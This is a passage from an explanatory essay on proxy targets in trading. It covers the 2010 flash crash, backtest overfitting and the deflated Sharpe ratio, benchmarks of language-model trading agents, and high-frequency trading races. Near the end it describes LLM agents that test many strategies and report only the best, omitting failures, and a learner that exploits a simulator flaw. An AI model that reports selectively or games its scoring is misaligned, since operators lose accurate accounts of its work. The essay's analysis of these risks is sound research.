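| 91% or more | 10.1 or more | no limit |

The threshold is 91% because, if 91% of buyers resell, only 9% keep what they buy, and a program that sells 9% of volume takes up all the lasting demand in the market.

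On these figures, the feedback was probably weak over the whole day. The estimate of k may be too low for the worst minutes, because 38% is a full-day average and leaves out other traders who resold quickly. Bostrom's account, in which fast traders drove the program on by passing contracts among themselves, can be right only if the figure was much higher for at least a short time.

Volume rose fast. Figures in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a paper by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, work out to about 14,800 E-minis a minute between 2:30 and 2:35 and 49,500 a minute between 2:40 and 2:45. A program that kept to 9% of volume would have raised its sales from about 1,300 a minute to about 4,500. In the model, the program's sales and the resales that follow make up a share p(1 + k) of any such rise in volume. That share is 14% if k is 0.6 and 54% if k is 5, so on the lower estimate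 most of the increase came from other people's trading.

This weakens the feedback explanation, but the target was still flawed. Even if volume rose because other holders were rushing to sell, it was a poor guide to the number of willing buyers, and the program still sped up.

### Was the sale big enough to matter?

CME Group objected to the joint findings the day after they came out. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and under 9% of those traded while the program was running. The program made less than 5% of the sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and more than half of its contracts sold while the price was rising. CME Group also considered the program's method legitimate and normal, since targeting 9% of volume was a way to adapt to liquidity.

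The last point assumes that volume measured liquidity that afternoon, which is in dispute. The figures themselves are consistent with the joint findings, in which the program also sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the low. Its share of under 5% in the steepest minutes is not surprising either, because it followed the previous minute's volume and so fell behind whenever volume jumped. About half of its orders were also limit orders, some of which probably went unfilled as the price fell below them.

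The size of the sale is better judged against the gap between lasting sellers and lasting buyers than as a share of volume, because so much of the volume came from people who bought and sold in nearly equal amounts. Kirilenko and colleagues classified an account as a fundamental seller or buyer if its position changed over the day by at least 15% of the volume it traded. Between 2:32 and the low, fundamental sellers' net sales exceeded fundamental buyers' net purchases by 33,944 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, roughly as many as the entire gap.

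That comparison shows that a sale can be less than a tenth of trading volume and still be more than a market's buyers want to buy and hold. It does not prove that the program caused the crash, because without the program prices would have been different and other people would have traded differently.

Such a sale can disrupt the market without any volume rule. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 sale with large sales that coincided with earlier market falls, including the crash of 1987 and the drop of January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of futures that a rogue trader had accumulated. A person who tried to sell $4.1 billion of futures in twenty minutes by telephone would probably have hurt the market too. The rule was at fault because it let the program sell that fast while buyers were disappearing.

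### Did fast traders cause it?

High-frequency traders were obvious suspects, so Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether they had behaved unusually. They measured second by second how traders' holdings moved with the price over the three days before the crash, then checked whether that relationship changed on 6 May. It did not change significantly for the 16 high-frequency accounts while the price was falling, but it did change for the slower market makers, some of whom dropped out.

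Normal behaviour can still do damage in an abnormal market, and these traders normally acted very quickly to avoid being caught by a price change. On the three earlier days, they made about a third of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a price already on offer. Their share rose to 58% for the last 100 contracts bought this way before the lowest selling price went up, so they often took the last contracts at the old price. They behaved in much the same way before the price fell, and they did so again on 6 May. Shortly before that day's low, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

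This evidence fits the idea that the target was badly chosen. The volume rule could fail without fast traders panicking or malfunctioning, because it counted their trades in full even though they had never been willing to hold many contracts.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anybody can trade with them. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply may place large orders to sell at a little above the market price. These make it look as though many people want to sell, so other traders and their programs lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders. The CFTC alleged that Sarao had spoofed on the day of the crash and had "directly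 contributed" to it.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Culprit Seen as Childlike Gamer Not Fit for Prison*. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years, but BNN Bloomberg (2020) reports that even the Justice Department opposed more time in prison, citing his "extraordinary cooperation" and a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he also agreed to forfeit almost $13 million.

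Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing doesn't settle whether his spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with order-book data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011, recorded to the thousandth of a second. Prosecutors had alleged that Sarao's program typically placed orders to sell 2,400 contracts, 600 at each of the fourth to seventh best selling prices in the book. The researchers estimated that an extra 2,400 contracts at those prices lowered the E-mini price by an average of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one percent) over the next five seconds. In the final minutes of the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much.

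Even this tiny effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May. The researchers suggest this may be because Sarao's program was running on a day when prices fell for other reasons. They found that the large sale, together with the unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash.

Their estimate may understate the effect of Sarao's fake orders, which would favour the prosecutors. It is an average over mostly ordinary days, and the same orders might have had much more influence when real buyers were scarce. The researchers also concede that they cannot rule out a larger effect if other programs were watching that part of the order book and their reactions drove slower traders out of the market. Even so, Sarao looks like a minor contributor at most. CME Group (2015) was not persuaded by the case against him either, and responded to his arrest by recalling that it had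 studied the crash and concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market had not caused it. That is a surprising description of the regulators' joint findings, in which the main event was a sale of futures.

### When buyers in other markets disappear

A different explanation starts with very similar assets trading in several places. A fund called SPY follows the same index as the E-mini, but it trades on share exchanges, mostly near New York, while the E-mini trades in Chicago. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When somebody sells many E-minis, arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY, so the seller in Chicago indirectly reaches buyers in New York.

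*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this link broke. The seller could then rely only on buyers in the same market, which can be extremely expensive. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017), a plain account of the research, explains that prices for the same thing in different places diverged unusually far seconds before they crashed. This happened with the E-mini and SPY, and with the 31 index shares that crashed hardest. An INSEAD Knowledge article, from Yueshen's business school, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

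The timing suggests that the broken link made the crash worse but did not start it. Aldrich and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same research that puts the break between the E-mini and SPY at roughly 2:44:27, a minute before the low but more than two minutes after the steep fall began. They also suggest that arbitrageurs may have stopped trading because they had reached their position limits after buying E-minis and selling SPY through a long one-way fall. If so, the large sale may have helped push them to those limits, and the break that the fragmented-markets explanation relies on would be partly a result of the sale.

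It also identifies a weakness in the volume rule that is unrelated to fast traders. On a normal day, demand from buyers in other markets backed each contract traded in Chicago. That demand was missing in the last minute of the crash, but the program counted volume the same way. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it.

Bad information may also have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late just as the crash started, and that prices began to recover once the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports were labelled as delayed. They call this preliminary, since heavy trading could have caused the delays. IESE Insight's *Market liquidity* describes work by the economists Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives, who argue that a market stops absorbing risk when traders cannot see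 how much others are buying or selling. CME Group had said in the program's defence that nobody else knew the total size of its order. If Cespa and Vives are right, that secrecy may have made the crash worse, because traders could not tell a single large hedge from a broad sell-off.

### Where the word "proxy" helps

The idea of a proxy explains what the program did in 2010 better than it explains the crash as a whole. If Waddell & Reed had changed only the target, so that the program sold only while the price was within 1% of its level at 2:32, it would have stopped selling well before the low. This target would have been imperfect too, because the company would have been left with an incomplete hedge and would have lost money if share prices had kept falling. But it would have taken some account of what the sale was costing. Prices might have crashed anyway, because so few buyers were left.

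The word is less useful for the market makers who withdrew and the arbitrageurs who reached their limits. They were protecting their own money and did so fairly successfully. The harm came because other people had relied on them without any promise that they would stay. This is closer to Hall's concern that what suits each trader may not suit the market.

Spoofing does depend on a proxy, but the victims are the ones using it. Their programs use the orders in the book to measure how much people want to buy and sell, and a spoofer distorts that measure by placing orders without intending to trade. Whatever Sarao contributed to the crash, his method was an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which somebody with other goals breaks the link between a proxy and what it is meant to measure.

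The clearest victims of a badly chosen target may have been ordinary investors who had placed *stop-loss orders*. Such an order sells a share once its price falls to a chosen level, usually at whatever price is available. Someone who owned a share worth $40 might have set the level at $36, expecting to lose about $4 at worst. But the order guaranteed only that the share would be sold, and in an almost empty order book the highest bid could be a few cents. The joint findings mention many such orders among the sales that pushed individual shares down. Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Nasdaq, one of the exchanges, announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% off the market price, which gave no relief to an investor whose share had sold at half price.

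## Does a good measured record predict later profit?

Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, but a fund that picks a strategy because it did well in a backtest may need years to find out that it is worthless. A worthless strategy and a good one going through a bad period can produce the same returns. Trying many strategies and keeping the one with the best record is enough to cause this problem, even if all the software works.

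### How a search produces a record from nothing

Suppose a researcher tests ten strategies on one year of prices, and none has any real ability to make money, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their measured ratios will still vary by luck, roughly following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher keeps the strategy with the highest measured ratio, it will have been selected for luck rather than ability.

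Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how good the luckiest will look. If N is the number of independent strategies tried, the expected best ratio is approximately

(1 − γ) Z(1 − 1/N) + γ Z(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here e is about 2.718, γ (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) is about 0.577, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For ten trials, Z(0.9) is 1.28 and Z(0.963) is 1.79, so the expected best ratio is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.57. For 100 trials it is 2.53, and for 1,000 about 3.3. Going from ten trials to 1,000 only about doubles the expected best ratio, so the first few trials account for much of the inflation.

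A longer backtest helps, because luck averages out over time. With y years of data, the expected best ratio falls by a factor of √y. Even so, Bailey and colleagues calculate that 45 worthless strategies are enough to produce a ratio of 1 on five years of data, and seven on two years. A researcher can try that many strategies without noticing, because a single strategy with seven yes-or-no settings, such as whether to trade on Fridays, has 128 versions.

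They also generated 1,000 days of random prices, about four years' worth, and tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on them. The versions differed in the day of the month on which they traded, how long they held a position, how large a loss made them sell, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best version bought on the eleventh business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1% according to a standard test that did not account for the other 8,799 versions.

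The formula gives almost the same ratio, 2.53 / √4 = 1.27, for only 100 independent trials over four years. The match may be a coincidence because this was one random series, but the order of magnitude makes sense. Buying on the eleventh day is nearly the same bet as buying on the twelfth, so 8,800 versions of one rule give far fewer than 8,800 independent chances to get lucky.

An overfit strategy may later break even rather than lose money. In another simulation, Bailey and colleagues took 1,000 random series and chose the one with the best first half. Its Sharpe ratio was typically about 1.7 in the first half and about zero in the second. The second-half results were worse when they made the simulated profits drift back towards a fixed level. The strategies that had done best in the first half then had the furthest to fall, so they tended to do worst in the second.

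They conclude that a good backtest can be a sign of future losses, and point out that most hedge fund strategies have returns that depend on earlier returns. This point is weaker evidence than the simulation, because dependence can also mean that good months tend to follow good months, in which case a strong first half would be a good sign.

### Counting the failures

The same paper compares hidden trials to an old fraud. A swindler emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. The next month he writes only to the people who got the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After ten months, ten people have seen him get ten forecasts right in a row. Nothing in those ten emails is false, so the recipients could expose him only by learning about the other 10,230 people. A researcher who shows a client only the best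 backtest likewise hides the other trials, usually without intending to deceive.

The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, puts the missing information back. It compares the measured ratio with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would have reached. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives the formula as

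DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

SR is the strategy's measured ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The threshold SR₀ is the expected best ratio from the earlier formula, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials. Φ turns the result into a probability, roughly the confidence that the strategy's true ratio is above the threshold.

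The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. γ₃ is their skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and γ₄ is their kurtosis, which is high when extreme returns are common. Both adjustments count against a strategy that earns small, steady profits and occasionally loses a great deal. But they work only if the record already includes a large loss, so the seller of crash insurance would still pass after three quiet years.

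Suppose a researcher tries strategies whose results differ only by luck, and one has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over a year of daily returns that are close to normally distributed. Its deflated Sharpe ratio depends heavily on how many strategies the researcher tried.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 66% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 30% |
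| 1,000 | 3.3 | 10% |

To calculate this, a reader needs to know the length of the record, the shape of the return distribution, the number of trials and how widely their results varied. Backtests usually include the first two. The reader can learn the other two only if the researcher keeps and discloses the failed trials. *Machine Learning*, a paper on the website of the large investment firm AQR, calls this disclosure the key to the problem.

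The threshold can become very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of models that make quick trading decisions, had logged 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of data. The threshold was then 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came close.

A count of trials is reliable only if the record of them is complete. People forget ideas they abandoned after a glance at a chart, and they rarely count what earlier researchers tried on the same prices. Gencay avoided part of this problem by having language models search for strategies and running every candidate through one evaluation program that logged it. The models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, generated up to 100 candidates per search, using 453 American shares and 39 exchange-traded funds, which people can buy and sell like shares.

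Gencay also estimated how often the winner of a search would turn out to be a below-average choice. The method cuts the past data into 16 blocks, finds the best strategy on eight of them, checks how it ranks on the other eight, and repeats this for every way of choosing the eight. Together with tests on later data, these checks rejected every strategy the models had found. Simple buy-and-hold portfolios passed, so it was possible to pass the tests.

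The tests on held-back data were hard to pass, though. A Sharpe ratio measured over y years varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years of new data before its measured ratio was likely to be two standard deviations above zero. Gencay likewise says that moderate profits take decades of data or many separate bets to confirm. Some of the rejected strategies may have had a real advantage too small to detect in the four or nine years of data held back for testing.

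### 888 strategies after their backtests

Quantopian was a website where the public could write and backtest trading programs. Its staff could see how often users had tested each program and how it performed on later data, which outside researchers can rarely see. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these programs, each with at least six months of market data from after its author had finished it.

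The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later performance also grew with the number of backtests a user had run, as would be expected from overfitting. The variability of a strategy's returns and the size of its fall from its peak were better predictors. A machine-learning model trained on many such features explained 17% of the variation among strategies left out of its training data.

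The 2.5% is less damning than it looks because six months is a short test. Luck alone gives annual Sharpe ratios measured over six months a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them perfectly would explain only 0.25 / (0.25 + 2), or 11%, of the variation in later results. The machine-learning model explained more than 11%, so more of the variation was predictable than this example assumes. The backtested ratio, which a user would naturally pick a strategy by, explained at most about a seventh as much as the model did.

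### When other people trade on the discovery

Strategies published in academic journals have passed stricter tests. Researchers can also use them to separate two reasons a strategy may disappoint, which are overfitting and other investors starting to use it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors from 80 published studies. A predictor is any characteristic of shares, such as their return over the past year, that is supposed to forecast which ones will do better than others. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best forecasts and sold short the fifth with the worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

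McLean and Pontiff then compared returns across three periods. The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month during the years the original researchers had studied, 0.402% between the end of those years and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Because the mix of predictors differs slightly between periods, they also compared each predictor's returns across the periods. Relative to the years originally studied, returns were 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

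The middle period, which lasted 56 months on average, lets us tell the two causes apart. A pattern that was only an accident of the original data should disappear as soon as those data end, whether or not anyone has read about it. The 26% fall is therefore an estimate of overfitting, and probably too high, since some investors will have seen drafts or heard the researchers speak and begun to trade. The further fall of 32 percentage points came after publication, when overfitting should already have had its full effect. McLean and Pontiff treat this further fall as a lower limit on the effect of other people's trading.

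Several details support this. After publication, people traded the shares in these portfolios more, and sold more of the unattractive ones short. Returns were also lower for predictors based on shares that are cheap and easy to trade, where competitors would move in fastest. The effect of publication remained after the researchers allowed for a general decline over time.

The two causes look identical in a fund's accounts. An overfit pattern never existed outside the data, which makes it an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A pattern that other investors have traded away was real when the researchers measured it, but it shrank as investors trying to profit from it changed prices. This is close to the causal form. A deflated Sharpe ratio can correct for overfitting, but no statistic from past data can show how many people will copy a strategy next year.

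### The case that most published patterns are real

If overfitting accounts for at most about a quarter of the average published return, then most of that return was genuine. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) defend published research on a larger scale in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, which covers 153 factors in 93 countries. A factor is a portfolio built on a predictor like those McLean and Pontiff studied. Hou, Xue and Zhang had earlier found statistically significant returns for only 35% of factors, whereas Jensen and colleagues find them for 82.4%.

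They explain the difference step by step. A longer sample, additional factors and changes in how they built the portfolios raise the rate from 35% to 55.6%. Leaving out factors that the original researchers had never found significant raises it to 61.3%. The largest remaining step, to 82.4%, comes from testing alpha instead of the raw return. Alpha is a portfolio's return minus what it should have earned from its exposure to the market.

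The choice between raw return and alpha matters most for portfolios that tend to move against the market. Suppose a portfolio holds safe shares and is short an equal value of risky ones, so that it should lose 1% whenever the market gains 1%. If the market beats safe government bills by 6% in a year and the portfolio breaks even, its raw return is zero but its alpha is 6%. Judged by raw return, the strategy would count as a failed replication, even though the theory behind it predicted exactly this result.

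A standard correction for the number of factors tested lowers the rate to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method, which starts by assuming that every alpha is zero and then estimates each one using data from similar factors and other countries as well as its own. This brings the rate back to 82.4%. Their most cautious adjustment for journals' preference for positive results lowers it to 79.8%.

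In their view, anyone who starts out sceptical should expect the decline that McLean and Pontiff found. A measured alpha is probably partly luck, so it should be smaller later, just as the broker's best execution algorithm would probably save less next month. They also found that factors with higher alphas in the original data generally had higher alphas afterwards. But returns fell somewhat more than their model predicts, and they acknowledge that overfitting or competition could be the reason.

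Two of the three authors work for AQR, which manages money and may use similar methods. They disclose this and have published their data and code, so sceptics can check each step. Even if their results are right, a given factor may not be worth trading, because a statistically significant alpha may be too small to cover an investor's trading costs.

The length of the record and the extent of the search help explain why the published factors and the Quantopian strategies gave different results. The studies that McLean and Pontiff collected used 27 years of data on average. Over that period, the best of 100 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of only 0.49, compared with 2.53 over one year. Researchers also had to persuade referees that their idea made sense. A measured record can predict later profit if it covers many years and few strategies were tried to find it. A fund that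 lets a program try thousands of strategies on a few years of prices meets neither condition.

### News from the future

A backtest can also mislead by using information that nobody had at the time. This error is called *look-ahead*, and it is easy to introduce by accident. American share trading closes at 4 p.m. in New York, and many companies announce their earnings a few minutes later. If a researcher matches headlines to prices by date, a headline from 4:05 is paired with the 4:00 closing price. The simulated trader then uses the headline to buy at a price from before the news.

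In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested how timing affects the measured profit of a simple trading rule. The rule bought a share for a day after a headline reported that the company had beaten earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and sold it short after a miss or a cut. With 2026 headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang released each headline at its true time and let the rule trade at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

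The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned an average of 103 basis points when the headlines were matched to prices by date, and that gain more than accounts for the rule's whole profit. The trades lost an average of 8.3 basis points once the headlines were released at the right time, because the price already reflected the news by the next morning.

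Counting trials does not catch such an error. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that could see future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the test on 16 blocks. Both tests check for results that could be luck. This strategy's result was not luck, since it would have kept winning for as long as the simulator supplied future prices.

Language models introduce a second kind of leak, because their training data may include information about the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation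 fell to 0.25 and was not clearly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52 for 2022, while the small Llama 3.2 3B showed almost no recall of that year.

### Ninety-one runs with language-model traders

Wang built the rta-bench-1 benchmark to test LLM traders without these leaks. It replays the American market in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives market readings, its own portfolio, and prices and recent headlines for 56 large companies. It then places orders, and the simulator fills them at the next opening price and charges for each trade. The agent starts with $100,000, can hold up to ten shares, and cannot borrow or sell short.

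The model plays each period twice, once with real names and once "blind", with code names for companies and day numbers instead of dates. To check for look-ahead, the benchmark replays a finished run on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future has leaked. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. The check caught all of them when the agent had traded on the chosen days. When the days were fixed in advance, it missed 12 of the 16 leaks in the 2026 runs, because those days fell between the agent's decisions.

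In the main study, six models from four companies made 91 runs. Wang split each run's return into the part that came from exposure to the market as a whole, small companies, growth companies and shares that had recently risen, and the remainder, called alpha. In the typical run, these four exposures made up 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because one year of returns is so noisy that a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to count as significant. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which barely includes positive values.

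The agents' 9,101 individual buy and sell orders also showed little sign of skill. Wang compared each run's trades with thousands of random alternatives, swapping each share for another from the same industry on the same day. If the agents had no skill, their runs would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and they ranked at the 54th. The shares they sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

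A simple rule that followed price trends made more than any model's average in both rising periods, returning 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. The comparison slightly favors the rule because it was the best of five textbook rules in those two periods. The 56 companies on the list are also firms that are large today, so every strategy in 2020 was choosing among companies that would go on to do well. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% that year, against 17.2% for the index.

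Luck also made it hard to tell the models apart. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. Anyone who runs several models once each and keeps the winner is repeating the search over worthless strategies on a small scale. Live accounts, which some LLM traders now have, rule out leaks of future data, but each day happens only once, so nobody can rerun a result to see how much of it was luck.

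A higher news score made all five models that traded regularly more likely to buy a share, but the score had almost no relation to the next week's returns. Wang then removed the headlines for two models, and in another test gave them headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change clearly lowered their returns. Without headlines, returns were 0.3 points lower on average, with an interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher. With the wrong headlines, they were 2.2 points lower, and the interval includes a loss of about five points, so the news may have helped.

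Real names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts, although it remembered 2022 well. The main difference across all the models was that they held more shares when given real names. This makes memory less of a concern for Wang's results, but not for other backtests, because an agent with different instructions might make better use of what it remembers.

The agents followed rules reliably. In a smaller study, with nine shares and index funds, Wang added one sentence to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions, asking it to hold at least 30% in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor. The model's share of money in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs. Its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points, but its return did not change measurably and its choice of shares did not improve. In the same study, a simpler instruction always to hold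 30% in cash raised the return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020.

An agent can meet a cash rule on its own and check its progress by reading its own account. These agents pursued profit as instructed, but beating the market requires information that prices don't yet reflect, and hours-old public headlines gave them very little of it.

The results cover a narrow kind of agent. It called the model once per decision, had no tools or long-term memory, and traded only shares in very large companies, whose prices react quickly. The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-sized commercial ones, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do. They also don't show what any model could do with private data.

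### The search does the exploiting

An overfit strategy, like a program that has learned to exploit a flaw in its score, scores far better than its real performance justifies, and harder optimisation widens the gap. But in the test on random prices, the search, rather than the winning rule, exploited the backtest's weakness, by trying 8,800 rules and keeping the one whose score was most inflated by chance. The rule itself only bought on the eleventh business day and sold four days later. It did nothing to the backtest and would have made the same trades if nobody had scored them.

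A strategy can itself exploit a flaw in the score it is trained on. A reinforcement learner trained in a simulator that fills every order at the recorded price could learn to place enormous orders every time, because they are extremely profitable when they never move the price against it.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. Testing on new data exposes an overfit strategy, because the chance patterns it matched do not recur. But the learner that placed enormous orders can still use its trick if the new data go through the same simulator, so somebody has to fix the simulator, as Wang did by releasing each headline at the minute it was published.

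LLM agents can combine both problems. An agent told to find a profitable strategy may propose, test and revise dozens of candidates before its operator sees any results. Gencay points out that the more candidates the agent tries, the more it adds to the bias, and that the same is true of any agent that searches for solutions and reports its own best result. This can happen without any deception if the agent does what the operator asked and leaves out the failures, which the operator never asked to see.

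Gencay took both matters out of the agent's control by letting it build strategies only from approved ingredients, none of which used future data, and by having a separate program count its attempts. Instructing the agent not to use future data would have been a weaker safeguard, because the agent could still have accessed future prices.

An overfit strategy will usually just disappoint if a fund trades it with its own money. It becomes more dangerous when the fund borrows because the strategy's record looks good, and Bailey and colleagues warn that this often happens.

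## Does competition correct a bad target?

A firm that trades on a worthless strategy with its own money has costs on every trade, and better-informed rivals profit from its mistakes, so it has to change the strategy or eventually run out of money. If competition works like this, nobody needs to find the flaw in a target, because programs that pursue bad targets will lose to programs that pursue better ones.

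Competition corrects a bad target quickly only when the loss is easy to see. If one market maker quotes a spread of four cents and another quotes two, customers' order routers can switch to the cheaper one within a fraction of a second. But a fund that loses 2% a year would take about 34 years to lose half its money, and a few lucky years could hide the problem for much of that time. Competition should therefore work best on the cost of trading, which customers can compare from one order to the next.

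### What automated trading did to spreads and prices

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published new prices whenever the order book changed. The rollout began with six stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months and finished on 27 May. Trading programs could make far more use of the faster prices than people could, and the number of electronic messages about the most active stocks rose by about half.

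*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) compared shares that already had the software with shares still waiting for it, in a sample of 1,082. For the largest fifth of companies, the quoted half-spread (the distance from the best buying or selling price to the midpoint between them) narrowed by 0.50 basis points, about a tenth of its average for 2001 to 2005. The half-spread that traders actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points, against an average of 3.67. Spreads also narrowed for medium-sized companies, but not reliably for the smallest. Most of the smallest got the software at the very end, which left few shares to compare them with.

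A general rise or fall in the market would have affected both groups, so this is good evidence that automated trading lowered costs. It is weaker evidence that competition did so, because market makers' revenue per trade went up. Their programs could update an old price before a better-informed trader took it, and the market makers kept part of the money this saved. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that few firms had good programs at first because they took time to build.

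Automated trading also seems to have made prices more accurate. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, used Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks. They split each price movement into a lasting part, which they took to reflect new information, and a temporary part that later reversed. On balance, the firms traded in the direction of the lasting part and against the temporary part, even on the most volatile days. Suppose a pension fund's large order pushes a share from $10.00 to $10.04, although nothing about the company has changed. A firm that sells at $10.04 helps bring the price back down and profits when it falls.

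The records can't show what other traders would have done if these firms had stayed away. Brogaard and colleagues cite some evidence on that from Malinova, Park and Riordan, who studied a change in an exchange's message fees that led high-frequency traders to cut their activity. Spreads then widened, and small investors paid more to trade.

The size of the benefit is less certain. High-frequency firms could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead. Brogaard and colleagues point out that if the same information would have reached prices a few seconds later anyway, the gain to society may be small, or even negative once slower investors' losses are included. According to a more recent seminar abstract from Imperial College London, high-frequency traders account for 60–80% of the process by which information gets into prices, mostly through limit orders. That doesn't necessarily mean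 the benefit is large. Moriyasu, Wee and Yu also found that algorithmic trading narrows spreads much less after large market falls, when many investors most want to sell.

### The race for stale quotes

Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at $10.02 when index futures jump in Chicago, making the share worth $10.05. The old offer is now a *stale quote*. The market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so a buyer whose order arrives five microseconds (millionths of a second) before the cancellation gets the share for three cents less than it is worth.

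In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this race on the design of the market. One firm wins even if all of them have the same information and equally fast equipment. If five such firms react and one of them is the market maker that posted the quote, it tries to cancel while the other four try to buy, so it loses four times out of five. Market makers widen their spreads to cover these losses, so other investors pay more to trade.

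Firms also have a strong reason to get faster. Suppose five equally fast firms share $50 million a year from stale quotes, $10 million each. If one spends $8 million a year on a faster link and wins every race, its profit rises to $42 million. The others then have to buy the link too, and all five end up with $2 million. Together they spend $40 million a year, and prices adjust a few microseconds sooner. A firm that gave up its link would save $8 million but lose its $10 million share.

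Ordinary market data don't show most of this race, since an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead used the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange had sent each other, including notices that a firm was too late. They had 2.2 billion messages about shares in Britain's 350 largest listed companies, from 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quotes at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

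The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next participant by five to ten microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a rival's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its systems. All races together made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82% of them.

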